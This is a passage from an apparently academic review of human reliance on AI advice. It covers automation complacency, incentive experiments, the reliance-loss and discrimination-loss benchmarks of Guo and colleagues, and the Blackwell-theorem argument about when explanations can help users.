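Researchers who study aircraft and industrial plants had a similar debate long before explainable AI. Some reported *automation complacency*, in which operators stop watching a machine that usually works and then miss its failures. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with several instruments cannot watch them all at once, and so will miss some failures even when following the best possible schedule for checking them. Operators are complacent only if they check less often than that schedule requires, so researchers have to work out the schedule before they can judge whether an operator is complacent.

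The same reasoning applies to AI advice. Suppose a check costs 0.1 and catches every error, and the other numbers are as in the worked example. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check is worth 0.3 on average, so the user should check every answer. A check is worth only 0.03 if the AI is right 98% of the time, so the user should check none. A user who never checks will accept every wrong answer from both AIs, but is complacent only with the first.

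These calculations assume that the user knows how accurate the AI is. Someone who never checks will not find out if it gets worse, so an occasional check can be worth making for the information, even when that case alone would not justify it. If the user in the worked example thinks the AI is right 80% of the time when it is right 70% of the time, they will accept its advice and earn 0.4 per case instead of the 0.5 they would earn by working alone, which is a mistake even by their own standards. People can also misjudge their own accuracy or overestimate how tiresome a check will be.

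### What if someone else pays for the mistakes?

Suppose the user in the worked example works for a hospital, and each time a wrong answer replaces a right one, the hospital loses 10 units and the user loses 2. Over 100 cases, the user gains 10 units by accepting the AI's advice, after allowing for the extra mistakes, but the hospital loses 50. The user has reasoned well but has accepted too much advice from the point of view of the hospital, and presumably of its patients.

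Huang and colleagues study a general model of this conflict. A worker chooses how often to hand a task to the AI and how hard to check the result, while the institution puts more weight on success than the worker does. The worker's best choice is always one of three: do the task, hand it over unchecked, or hand it over and check it. Mixing them is never better, because if handing over one task is worthwhile, so is handing over every similar task. Two workers with almost the same skill at checking can therefore work in completely different ways.

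A more accurate AI can make the user's final decisions less accurate. If the AI in the worked example were right 70% of the time, it would fall below the 75% threshold, and the user would work alone and get 85% of cases right. If the AI improved to 80%, the user would start accepting its advice, and the accuracy of the decisions would fall to 80%.

A better way of checking, such as a new explanation, can also lower accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation lets the user catch 30% of its errors but reduces their payoff by 0.02 per case. Using the AI with this check gives the user a slightly higher payoff than working alone (0.515 per case, compared with 0.5), so they switch. But accuracy falls from 85% to about 78%, because the user now does a quick check instead of careful work.

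Huang and colleagues illustrate how to apply their model with data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with the AI's help, but took about a third less time with the AI. The difference in accuracy is only two cases, so it could easily be chance, and the researchers do not present the example as a test of the model. It does show the kind of trade involved, because the time saved benefits the clinician, while a missed finding can harm the patient.

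People can also have a duty to check. If a hospital employs someone specifically to catch an AI's errors, that person can't justify skipping the checks by how much effort it saved.

### Can better incentives solve the problem?

An employer can try to align the user's interests with its own. Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work a case out themselves and get it right. In theory, a bonus equal to the effort divided by the user's accuracy removes the reason to defer to a less accurate AI. In the worked example, this is 0.2/0.85, or about 0.24.

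They tested the idea on 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, but no explanation. They could follow the AI or choose to solve the image themselves, in which case the AI's answer disappeared. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus another 3p if they had solved the image themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving it themselves, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

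| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Followed the AI** | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| **Accuracy, all images** | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| **Accuracy, images where people usually beat the AI** | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| **Images completed** | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people followed the AI, so people clearly respond to what they are paid for. It is less certain that their decisions improved. The differences in overall accuracy were highly significant in the researchers' weighted analysis, but each was only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish from chance in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 people. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15 right answers per person in that group, compared with 16 in the group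 with no bonus.

Some participants chose to solve an image and then entered the AI's answer from memory to collect the bonus. People who could earn the bonus on every image appeared to do this 45.4% of the time, compared with 17.3% for people with no bonus. Part of the gap is because people who solve more images will more often reach the AI's answer on their own, but several participants wrote that they had copied the AI's answer for the money.

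People were already fairly selective without a bonus. They followed the AI on 22.1% of the images where people usually do better and on 73.4% of the images where the AI usually does better. The targeted bonus cut the 73.4% to 52.3%, so it also discouraged people from following the AI when it was more likely to be right.

### Does laboratory pay make people careless?

If people weigh effort against reward, they will often accept advice without checking it in experiments with small rewards. The first three maze studies paid participants $4 for about 20 minutes, however many answers they got right. A participant who cared only about money had no reason to check anything. Those who did check must have had other motives, and a few said they enjoyed the mazes. The rate at which crowd workers accept wrong advice may therefore be weak evidence of how often doctors would accept it when a mistake could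 kill someone.

But a decision with high stakes for the patient may not have high stakes for the doctor, and checking can take a lot of time and effort. Holstein and colleagues expect the problem to be serious in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where people have large caseloads and little time, and their pay may not reflect the value of an independent judgment. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to engage with explanations of predictions for individual patients. The clinicians asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated, which they would need to check only once.

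## What do rational-agent benchmarks say about agreeing with wrong answers?

Counting accepted wrong answers cannot show whether a user was careless or did as well as anyone could with the same information. Some researchers have therefore calculated how an ideally rational user would score in an experiment and compared participants' scores with that benchmark.

### What do the usual measures count?

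*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed two ratios that later experiments have adopted. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the user switches to the AI's answer when the AI is right and the user's first answer was wrong. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the user keeps a right first answer when the AI is wrong. Someone who always knew which answer was right would score 100% on both.

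In the running example, the ideal user follows the AI in a disagreement only if its explanation is convincing. Explanations are convincing for 90% of the AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so this user has a relative AI reliance of 90% but a relative self-reliance of only 40%. By the usual measure, they over-rely on the AI in 84 of the 140 cases where over-reliance is possible. But they could keep more of their own right answers only by also rejecting more good advice, which would lower their score in this example.

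Schemmer and colleagues accept that 100% on both ratios is unattainable in practice. If all of an AI's errors were random, they write, nobody could spot them, and the best policy would be to follow either the user or the AI, whichever was more accurate. They also call reliance appropriate when the user and the AI together outscore each of them alone, and the ideal user passes this test with 832 right decisions. The problem is that papers using the scheme, such as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), still label each case of giving up a right answer for wrong advice as "over-reliance", regardless of what the user could have known.

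Each ratio is also easy to misread on its own. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was fake. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

| | No explanation | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| **Switched when the AI was right** | 29.6% | 38.9% |
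| **Switched when the AI was wrong** | 28.1% | 30.6% |
| **Accuracy before advice** | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| **Accuracy after advice** | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People given AI advice without explanations mostly stuck to their first answers, and they followed right advice hardly more often than wrong advice. The paper concludes that they could recognise wrong advice because they kept their right answers 72% of the time, but their tendency to stick to first answers would also explain that figure.

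The highlights seem to have helped people choose which advice to follow. People who saw them switched to right advice more often (p = .05), with no significant difference in how often they switched to wrong advice. Half the advice in this experiment was wrong, so following more of it at random would have pulled people's scores towards 50%. Instead, the advice raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the group with highlights and lowered it by 1.6 points in the other group, a significant difference (p = .02). The evidence is not strong, because the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly.

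When the two ratios move in opposite directions, they can't show whether people gained overall, because they leave out how often each kind of disagreement came up. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples led people to correct more of their own mistakes than feature-based explanations alone did, which raised relative AI reliance. They also led people to give up more of their right answers than having no explanation did, which lowered relative self-reliance.

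A final score alone is no better. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that an explanation can raise accuracy merely by making people follow the AI more. Their definitions imply that

final accuracy = AI's accuracy + right overrides − wrong overrides,

with each kind of override measured as a share of all cases. The ideal user in the running example overrides the AI 80 times, 56 times rightly and 24 times wrongly, and so gets 32 more cases right than the AI does. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the gain from explanations came from fewer wrong overrides, with no measurable increase in right ones.

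### How does the benchmark work?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure separately how often people follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it. They treat the user as picking, in each case, between the user's own answer and the AI's. The reliance level is then a conditional probability:

reliance level = P(final answer is the AI's | the AI's answer ≠ the user's own).

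They then compare four scores.

- The *rational baseline*, *R*₀, is the expected score of always following the AI or always following oneself, whichever is better. In the running example it is 800.
- The *rational benchmark*, *R*, is the expected score of an ideal user who knows the relevant probabilities and uses all the information shown. In the example it is 832. (The example counts the explanation as part of that information, as Guo and colleagues do in the conference version of their paper.)
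- The *benchmark at the user's own reliance level*, *R*ₘ, is the expected score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user did, but can choose in which cases.
- *B* is the real user's score.

To find *R*ₘ, the researchers rank the disagreements by how much more likely the AI is to be right than the user. The ideal user follows the AI in the highest-ranked cases until the quota is reached. If a real user follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, or 228 cases, an ideal user with the same quota would follow it only in cases with convincing explanations and would get about 800 of the 1,000 cases right.

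The difference *R* − *R*₀ is what an ideal user gains by choosing case by case, which is 32 right decisions here. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀).

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by following it in the wrong cases. Together they add up to the full gap between the user's performance and the benchmark. A total of 1 means the user performs as well as the baseline, and a higher total means the user performs worse.

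The table applies the formulas to five ways of handling the 380 disagreements.

| When the user follows the AI | Disagreements where user follows AI | Wrong answers accepted | Right decisions, all 1,000 cases | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When the explanation is convincing** | 300 | 84 | 832 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always** | 380 | 140 | 800 | 1.00 | 0 |
| **In 300 random cases** | 300 | about 111 | about 779 | 0 | 1.66 |
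| **In 228 random cases** | 228 | 84 | 760 | 0.99 | 1.26 |
| **Never** | 0 | 0 | 700 | 4.13 | 0 |

The ideal user and the user who follows the AI in 228 random cases both accept 84 wrong answers in disagreements, but the ideal user makes 72 more right decisions. An experimenter who counted only the accepted wrong answers would rate them equal. The user who never follows the AI shows no over-reliance but has the worst score in the table. The user who always follows the AI accepts more wrong answers than the user who follows it in 300 random cases, but still does better overall.

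Guo and colleagues say they took this approach because of an inconsistency in the literature. When people with an AI's help do worse than the AI alone, they appear to have followed it too little. But researchers who break down the errors by outcome often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and so report over-reliance. Both descriptions can fit the same data, as they did in the used-car experiment. The benchmark removes the conflict by comparing each user's reliance with a single ideal level.

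The formulas measure losses in score because a gap in reliance level may not affect the score. If the user and the AI were both guessing, every reliance level would earn the same score, and it would be pointless to call anyone over-reliant.

The benchmark in this form does not account for effort. A user who accepts everything has a reliance loss of 1, even if they sensibly decided that 32 more right decisions were not worth reading 380 explanations.

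### How do earlier experiments compare with the benchmark?

Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve accuracy on the law school questions by making people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data. In every group, participants did better than the baseline but closed only a small part of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. Every group, including the one that saw no explanations, also followed the AI more often than the ideal user would, so by the definition above they all over-relied on it. But the benchmark at their own reliance level was very close to the full benchmark, so following the AI too often accounted for little of their loss. Most of the loss came from following it in the wrong cases. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

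People can follow the AI too often and lose little by it. An ideal user follows the AI only when it is more likely than they are to be right. Someone who goes slightly past that threshold also follows the AI when it is slightly less likely to be right, which loses almost nothing on average. The law school questions also had several possible answers, so a participant and the AI could disagree and both be wrong. In those cases, it made no difference whom the participant followed.

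If this is right, making people more sceptical of all advice would have helped them very little, because they needed to change which advice they accepted. The reanalysis therefore weakens the claim that explanations did harm by making people too willing to agree, but not the complaint that explanations failed to show people when to agree.

Guo and colleagues analysed only the law school questions, on the grounds that the original conclusions were the same for the reviews. But on the book reviews, explanations had improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, so the result may not carry over. The original experiment also showed participants the advice from the start, so nobody knows what each would have answered alone. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate reliance by treating that answer as a random draw from people's answers to the same question, presumably those of the group that worked without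 help.

The results look quite different for Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was far more accurate than unaided people. Participants in every group did worse than the baseline of always following the AI. In the groups with explanations, they followed the AI so seldom that even the benchmark, a perfectly rational user who relied on it equally often, did worse than this baseline.

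The full benchmark was only slightly above the baseline because people couldn't tell real reviews from fake ones, so their guesses added almost nothing to the AI's answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. The small gap also makes the loss figures harder to interpret, since both formulas divide by it.

People who saw a heatmap and people who saw a statement of the AI's accuracy had similar reliance losses, but the accuracy group had less discrimination loss. This difference is hard to explain because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it could not show which recommendations were bad. The researchers suggest that the figure helped people see when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. Perhaps it led people to override the AI only when they felt sure of their own answer, but the analysis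 doesn't test this.

In a third reanalysis, Guo and colleagues looked at an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's prediction together with the case, and others made their own prediction first. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first was also one of the cognitive forcing designs in the meals experiment, where the gains on wrong advice and the losses on right advice roughly cancelled out. Both results would make sense if the design mainly changes how much advice people accept and does little to help them tell good advice from bad.

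### Could anyone have reached the benchmark?

To calculate the benchmark, researchers need to know how likely the AI is to be right given what the user sees. This is easy in the running example, because the user sees only two kinds of explanation, each many times. But in a real experiment, every question is worded differently, so researchers know only whether the AI got that question right and have no identical question to compare it with.

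If researchers fit the ideal user to such data, that user knows how every case turns out. This is *overfitting*, in which a calculation picks up the chance details of one data set along with its general patterns. Guo and colleagues recognise this and treat the resulting score as an upper bound on the true benchmark, but they use it for their main results.

Suppose each of the 1,000 cases in the running example has a unique text. An overfitted ideal user would know who was right in every disagreement and would get 940 cases right. Compared with that user, someone who follows every convincing explanation and rejects every unconvincing one no longer looks ideal. They follow the AI in 79% of disagreements, compared with 63% for the overfitted user, and have a reliance loss of 0.43 and a discrimination loss of 0.34. They would count as over-reliant and as following the AI in the wrong cases, even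 though they used all the information they had.

Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound on the benchmark. They sort similar cases into groups and assume the ideal user knows only how often the AI and people are right within each group. An ideal user with more detailed information could ignore it and do just as well, so the true benchmark should be at least this high. They choose the number of groups by checking how well results from one random part of the data carry over to the rest.

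With this stricter method, the law school results still show a large gap between participants and the benchmark, a modest reliance loss and a large discrimination loss. The paper's list of rechecked results does not mention the finding that participants followed the AI too often, which is the one the running example suggests overfitting could produce.

The check may also be less strict than it sounds. There were only 20 law school questions, and if the random split divided participants' answers rather than whole questions, the same questions would appear on both sides. The method would then measure how well someone could do if they knew how the AI and other people perform on these 20 questions, which no participant knew, rather than how well a user could do on a new question. Some of the discrimination loss was therefore probably unavoidable for anyone in the participants' position, but the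 analysis can't show how much.

### When can an experiment show that people are biased?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that, as a general rule, researchers can blame a loss on bias only if they gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle. Participants need to know what choices they have, how they will be scored, and enough about how the information on the screen relates to the right answer to calculate the odds. Researchers should then judge the choice by those odds rather than by the outcome. For example, someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely has not made a mistake if it stays dry.

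They illustrate the rule with an imaginary experiment. Participants decide whether to book each of 20 flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays and is right 80% of the time. They start with $10 and lose 50 cents for each mistake. All participants see the AI's prediction and its confidence, and half also see an explanation. The group with explanations follows significantly more wrong predictions, so the imaginary researchers conclude that explanations promote over-reliance.

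Hullman and colleagues say that this conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody told the participants how often flights are late. The AI's confidence score can't make up for this missing information if it averages over predictions of on-time and late flights. For example, suppose the AI shows 60% confidence for 100 flights. It predicts that 40 will be on time, and is right about 36 of them. It predicts that the other 60 will be late, and is right about 24. A user should then reject its predictions of delay, which are right only 40% of the time, but the user sees only "60%". The researchers could fix this by reporting confidence separately for each kind of prediction, or by letting participants study past flights with known outcomes first.

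Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them the tasks had right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision in at least one condition, and only seven did so in every condition. Another four did not report enough detail to tell. Only seven clearly scored participants' decisions by the same rule that set their pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat sum, which left participants no financial reason to get the answers right. The researchers divided the studies between two people and discussed the hard cases, so a second reader might reclassify a few studies, but hardly enough to change the overall pattern.

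The experiment by Bansal and colleagues passed the test, Lai and Tan's passed in some conditions, and the two food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues failed. The food experiments' findings about behaviour are still valid, because random assignment can show that one design leads people to accept more wrong advice than another. Hullman and colleagues object only to the further claim that people in one of the groups decided badly.

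The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues came too late to be included in the count but has the same weakness. Their AI was 86% accurate on its test data, but the researchers picked the reviews so that half the advice was wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate the AI was. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used a similar design with 302 people and also withheld the 86% figure, to avoid biasing them. Users who knew the figure would have trusted the AI too much, since it was right on only half of these reviews. Without it, they had to guess from two practice reviews. They could not have worked out the ideal level of reliance in either case.

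Some results hold despite this objection. When Haduong and Smith gave people 30 seconds to earn a bonus on each review, participants who saw written rationales switched to right advice significantly less often and to wrong advice significantly more often. That is worse judgment regardless of the AI's accuracy, and participants could have done better without knowing any odds.

Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that participants also need no background figures if what they see on the screen already gives them the probability of each answer. For example, a reader who believed the population figures in Theta's self-contradicting explanation about Brazil could reject its answer without knowing how often Theta was right. Accepting that answer is much more likely to count as overreliance under the benchmark than a high acceptance rate across a whole experiment.

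Even a well-designed experiment that finds a loss leaves its cause open. Hullman and colleagues list four places where a user can go wrong:

- starting with the wrong idea of the odds;
- failing to take in what the screen shows;
- drawing the wrong conclusion from it;
- choosing badly given that conclusion.

A participant may also have misunderstood the task. The user who always follows the AI and gets 800 cases right may never read the explanations, as the shortcut view would predict. Or they may read every one and notice which are unconvincing, but not realize that an unconvincing explanation is a strong sign of a wrong answer. Their decisions would be the same in either case. Researchers could tell these two kinds of user apart by asking how convincing each explanation was, since only the second kind would have noticed the difference. They could also ask how likely the AI is to be right,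 before and after the user sees the explanation, but neither kind of user's estimate would change with the quality of the explanation.

### What do averages hide?

Suppose one user in the running example always follows the AI and another never does. They get 800 and 700 cases right, for an average of 750 at an average reliance level of 50%. An ideal user who followed the AI in 50% of disagreements would get about 784 right. Researchers who pooled the two users would find a discrimination loss of about 1.05 and conclude that people followed the AI in the wrong cases. But neither user has any discrimination loss, because neither chose between cases, and their errors come from following the AI too often or too rarely.

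Guo and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the benchmark at each participant's own reliance level before they average. But their conclusions are still about whole groups. A group with a reliance loss can include some people who need to trust the AI more and others who need to trust it less, so a design that shifted everyone's trust in the same direction would help some and harm others. Individual estimates are also rough, because a participant who answers 20 questions may disagree with the AI on only seven or eight of them, and one changed answer can then shift their reliance level by more than 10 percentage points.

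Discrimination loss also has more than one cause. A user who follows the AI in the wrong cases may be misjudging either when the AI is right or when they themselves are right. Guo and colleagues note that these errors call for different remedies, but that their formulas don't separate them. The formulas also assume that the user picks one of two answers, so they don't fit a doctor who would have estimated a 30% risk, sees the AI's estimate of 70%, and settles on 50%.

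## Can an explanation help a user who is already rational?

The ideal user in the rational benchmark already knows the relevant probabilities. According to Hullman, Guo and Ustun (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, an explanation adds nothing to that user's score if a program computes it only from the case and the AI's prediction, and the user can see both.

The result covers many of the explanations in the experiments described so far. Heatmaps of review text, lists of important features, and routes drawn through a maze all come from the input and the model.

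### Why does the ideal user gain nothing?

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is better than another. The theorem's main idea is *garbling*. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other signal without any more information about the truth. They may drop details, scramble them or add random errors. For example, if a nurse reads a thermometer and writes "fever" or "no fever" on a chart, the note is a garbling of the reading, even if the nurse occasionally writes the wrong one by accident.

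*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the theorem as three equivalent statements:

- The weaker signal is a garbling of the stronger one.
- Any strategy a person could follow with the weaker signal is also open to a person with the stronger one.
- Every decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule does at least as well with the stronger signal, whatever they believed beforehand and whatever is at stake.

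The nurse's note can't be more useful to a doctor than the reading itself, because a doctor who has the reading could write the note herself, with the same rate of errors, and then act on it as she would have acted on the nurse's.

For the proof, let *X* be the case, *Ŷ* the AI's prediction and *Z* the explanation. Let *R*(·) be the ideal user's expected score given the information in brackets.

1. *Z* is computed from *X* and *Ŷ*, so an ideal user who sees those two could work out *Z* unaided. Seeing it therefore can't raise the score: *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) ≤ *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).
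2. A user who sees all three can ignore *Z*, so seeing it can't lower the score either: *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) ≥ *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*).
3. The two scores are therefore equal.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Once the user knows the case and the prediction, this explanation was certain to appear whether the AI is right or wrong, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The result also holds if the program uses randomness, as language models usually do when they write, provided the randomness is independent of the truth.

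The AI calculates its prediction from the case, so by the same argument the ideal user gains nothing from the prediction and doesn't need an AI advisor. To meet that standard with X-rays, a doctor would have to know the probability of disease for every possible pattern of light and dark on the film.

This is consistent with the running example, in which explanations took the ideal user from 800 right decisions to 832. That user knew the two records and how often explanations were convincing, but had reduced each case to a yes or a no. Suppose an explanation is convincing exactly when the case contains a certain detail. A user who knew what the detail meant could look for it in the case and make 832 right decisions without reading any explanations. The explanations add 32 right decisions for a user who can't do that.

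### Which users can gain?

Hullman, Guo and Ustun describe two kinds of limited user whom such an explanation might help.

The *misinformed* user extracts too little from the case, as if seeing a garbled version of it. In the running example, a user who misreads the telling detail in one disagreement in ten would get about 816 cases right without explanations. A user who misreads it in one disagreement in four would do best to ignore their own impression and always follow the AI, which would get them 800 right. An explanation that pointed out the detail clearly would bring either user up to 832. This works only if the explanation is easier to interpret than the case, which the paper calls an implicit assumption behind showing people explanations. The highlighted maze routes met that condition, but the same routes written out in words mostly didn't.

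People do seem to miss a lot of the available information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake. They estimated that the AI's predictions alone would give an ideal user about 65% of what could be learned from all the available information. People's own judgments would give about 15%, and their judgments after seeing the AI's prediction only about 30%, less than half as much as the prediction itself. People also used one clue, a flickering face, less than the AI did. An explanation that drew attention to it might have helped, though the reanalysis could not test that.

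The *misoptimizing* user has sound beliefs but chooses badly, perhaps for lack of time. In the paper's model, this user picks the better option more often than the worse one, but not always. If a right answer earns one point, a user who correctly believes the AI has a 72% chance of being right follows it only 61% of the time. The paper suggests an explanation can help by making the user judge whether the AI's answer is correct. The user then follows the AI with a probability equal to its chance of being right, and otherwise chooses as before.

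That remedy is less reassuring in the running example. It helps when the explanation is convincing, raising the rate of following the AI from 61% to 89%. But it also raises the rate from 40% to 58% when the explanation is unconvincing and the AI has only a 30% chance of being right. The user's total improves from about 767 to 799, one short of what they would get by always following the AI. Most of this improvement comes from deferring more often to an AI that is usually right, rather than from better judgment.

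Users also need to know something about the subject to benefit. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) proved a related result about people who know nothing about it. Their result applies, for example, to an alien who can't read any human language and has to sort articles by topic with an AI's help. If the AI highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the AI associates these symbols with the sports category. But the alien can't judge whether the association is correct, so it does best to follow the AI every time. Explanations derived from the model can therefore teach such a user how the model behaves, but not where it goes wrong. They can only help users who know something about the subject but not everything.

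Chen and colleagues also ran experiments in which they disguised the information so that people's ordinary intuitions no longer applied. People then agreed with the AI more. They also agreed more when an explanation matched their intuitions. The researchers say these experiments don't directly test the theorem. Still, people who have lost their own basis for judging should defer more, though an experimenter who saw only the first result might call it overreliance.

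Explanations can also do harm, though never to the ideal user. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) considers people who systematically distort the conclusions they draw from evidence, and proves that Bayes' rule is the only updating rule in this class under which better information never lowers a person's payoff and raises it in at least some decisions. A user who overreacts to fluent reasons therefore has no guarantee that an explanation won't leave them worse off.

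### Does this make every response to an explanation a bias?

The no-gain result counts against one defence of accepting explained advice. Someone who had already used all the information in the case and knew the AI's record could not justify becoming more confident after seeing a heatmap, because they would be counting the same facts twice. Anyone who offers such a heatmap to improve decisions assumes that users fall short of this ideal.

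But a user can fall short of the ideal without being biased. The user who gets the detail wrong one time in ten may be working as carefully as anyone could. If they change their mind when an explanation points the detail out, they are responding correctly to something they didn't know. Hullman, Guo and Ustun do not apply their theorem to the dispute over bias, but a sensible test follows from it. A response is biased if it goes further than the explanation justifies for *that user*, given what they had already taken in. Under this test, a user who became just as confident after seeing random words highlighted would be biased.

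The proof also depends on assumptions that rarely hold in practice, including that the user knows how reliable the AI is. It doesn't rule out inferring an unfamiliar system's likely accuracy from the fact that it gives explanations, because whether it gives them depends on who built it, which the user can't learn from the case itself. The content of an explanation can also be evidence of reliability. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. An ideal user would already know how often the AI is right about scans with such marks, but a radiologist doesn't and so has good reason to be alarmed. Designers can also supply this knowledge directly. Chen and colleagues suggest telling users of a fake-review detector that, for instance, it is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is one of the words it relies on.

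The proof also assumes that the user has all the information the AI has. Suppose an AI has a patient's full medical history and the doctor has a one-page summary. If the explanation mentions a drug reaction from ten years ago that isn't in the summary, the doctor learns something she couldn't have worked out, and the first step of the proof fails. Hullman, Guo and Ustun warn researchers about a version of this problem, in which participants see simplified cases but the program computes explanations from the originals. Those explanations may help even an ideal user. The result still holds if the doctor has extra information that the AI lacks, because she can still work out the explanation from what she sees.

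Finally, an explanation may bring in an outside source. In Fok and Weld's example, someone asks an AI where Einstein was born, and it answers "Ulm" and shows a passage from a trusted reference work that says so. The user could not have produced that passage from the question and the answer. The documents in the fact-checking experiment were also outside sources.

A language model's written rationale is harder to classify. The model writes it from the question and a fixed set of learned numbers, so formally it is a calculation from the case, and an ideal user gains nothing from it. But an ideal user asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil would already know how likely that is, which requires a fair idea of the populations. Other users can learn something from the population figures. The theorem is still true in such a case, but it applies only to users who would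 not need the AI.

The reasonable-inference argument depends on these exceptions, though the paper doesn't make the connection. The argument is strong only where an explanation tells users something about the system, the case or the world that they could not have known. People judging reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study had feedback and could read the whole text, so highlights gave them little reason to accept more advice, unless they had skimmed over the highlighted words. Theta's users had no feedback and read facts that were new to them, so they had much better reason to take the explanations seriously, even though the explanations misled them.

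### How much could an explanation add?

Hullman, Guo and Ustun propose that researchers estimate three quantities when they evaluate an explanation.

- The *theoretic value* is how much better an ideal user would score with the case than with only the overall odds.
- The *human-complementary value* is how much better an ideal user would score with both the case and a person's own judgment than with the person's judgment alone.
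- The *behavioural value* is how much better real people score with the explanation than without it, which researchers measure in an experiment.

The first two names are a little misleading, because neither formula contains the explanation. Both formulas measure how much information the case contains that an explanation might help people use. If there is little such information, there is little that even a perfect explanation could help them use, and researchers can find this out before they pay for an experiment. The behavioural value can be negative, and it can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who knows only the overall odds.

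In the paper's worked example, people estimate house prices from each house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material. Knowing these facts cuts an ideal user's average error by 24.2 percentage points, compared with knowing only the general spread of prices. The reduction is 9 points if the ideal user already has a person's estimate. People had evidently used much, but not all, of the relevant information in these facts when making their estimates.

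Guo and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to design an explanation. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers renamed two of the features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants couldn't interpret them. One AI used all six features, and the other used only the four that participants could interpret. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two AIs were about equally accurate.

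Some participants also saw SHAP values, a standard explanation that lists how many dollars each feature added to or subtracted from the AI's estimate. Others saw the same list with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people tended to lack. With the AI that used all six features, people improved on their first estimates by 5.96 percentage points when they saw no explanation. The ordinary list made almost no difference (5.88 points), while the highlighted list raised the improvement to 6.94 points.

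The researchers made the highlights using data on earlier participants' judgments of houses and the houses' sale prices. An ideal user would already know this information, so the no-gain result still holds for them, but it was new to the participants. With the AI that used only four features, people who saw highlights improved by 5.31 points. The average improvement across all three groups with that AI was 5.96 points, so if the groups were of similar size, the other two averaged about 6.3 points. Highlights may therefore do some harm when the AI has less to add. The researchers also designed the task to include this gap in participants' knowledge, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

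Hullman, Guo and Ustun applied their three measures to two familiar experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, they estimated a behavioural value of about 0.10 for heatmaps and about 0.08 for similar example reviews. A right answer scores 1, so these values mean about 10 and 8 more right answers per 100 reviews. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where people judged whether reviews were positive or negative, the behavioural values were close to zero.

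Researchers would have expected this from the human-complementary value. On the hotel reviews, people working alone could have gained about 36 points by copying the AI. On the beer and book reviews, people were already about as accurate as the AI and could read everything it could, so they had much less to learn from an explanation.

But a positive behavioural value doesn't show that people used the information. Random highlighting contains no information, yet by the earlier estimate it raised accuracy on the hotel reviews by at least five points. So at most about half of the heatmaps' 10-point gain can have come from *which* words they marked. The rest came from people deferring more to an AI they had underrated, and a sentence telling them to trust it could have produced the same benefit.

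Researchers also can't estimate any of these values without reliable data on how similar cases turned out. The paper acknowledges that this data doesn't exist for some decisions, such as which unusual start-up to invest in. Screening health proposals has much the same problem.

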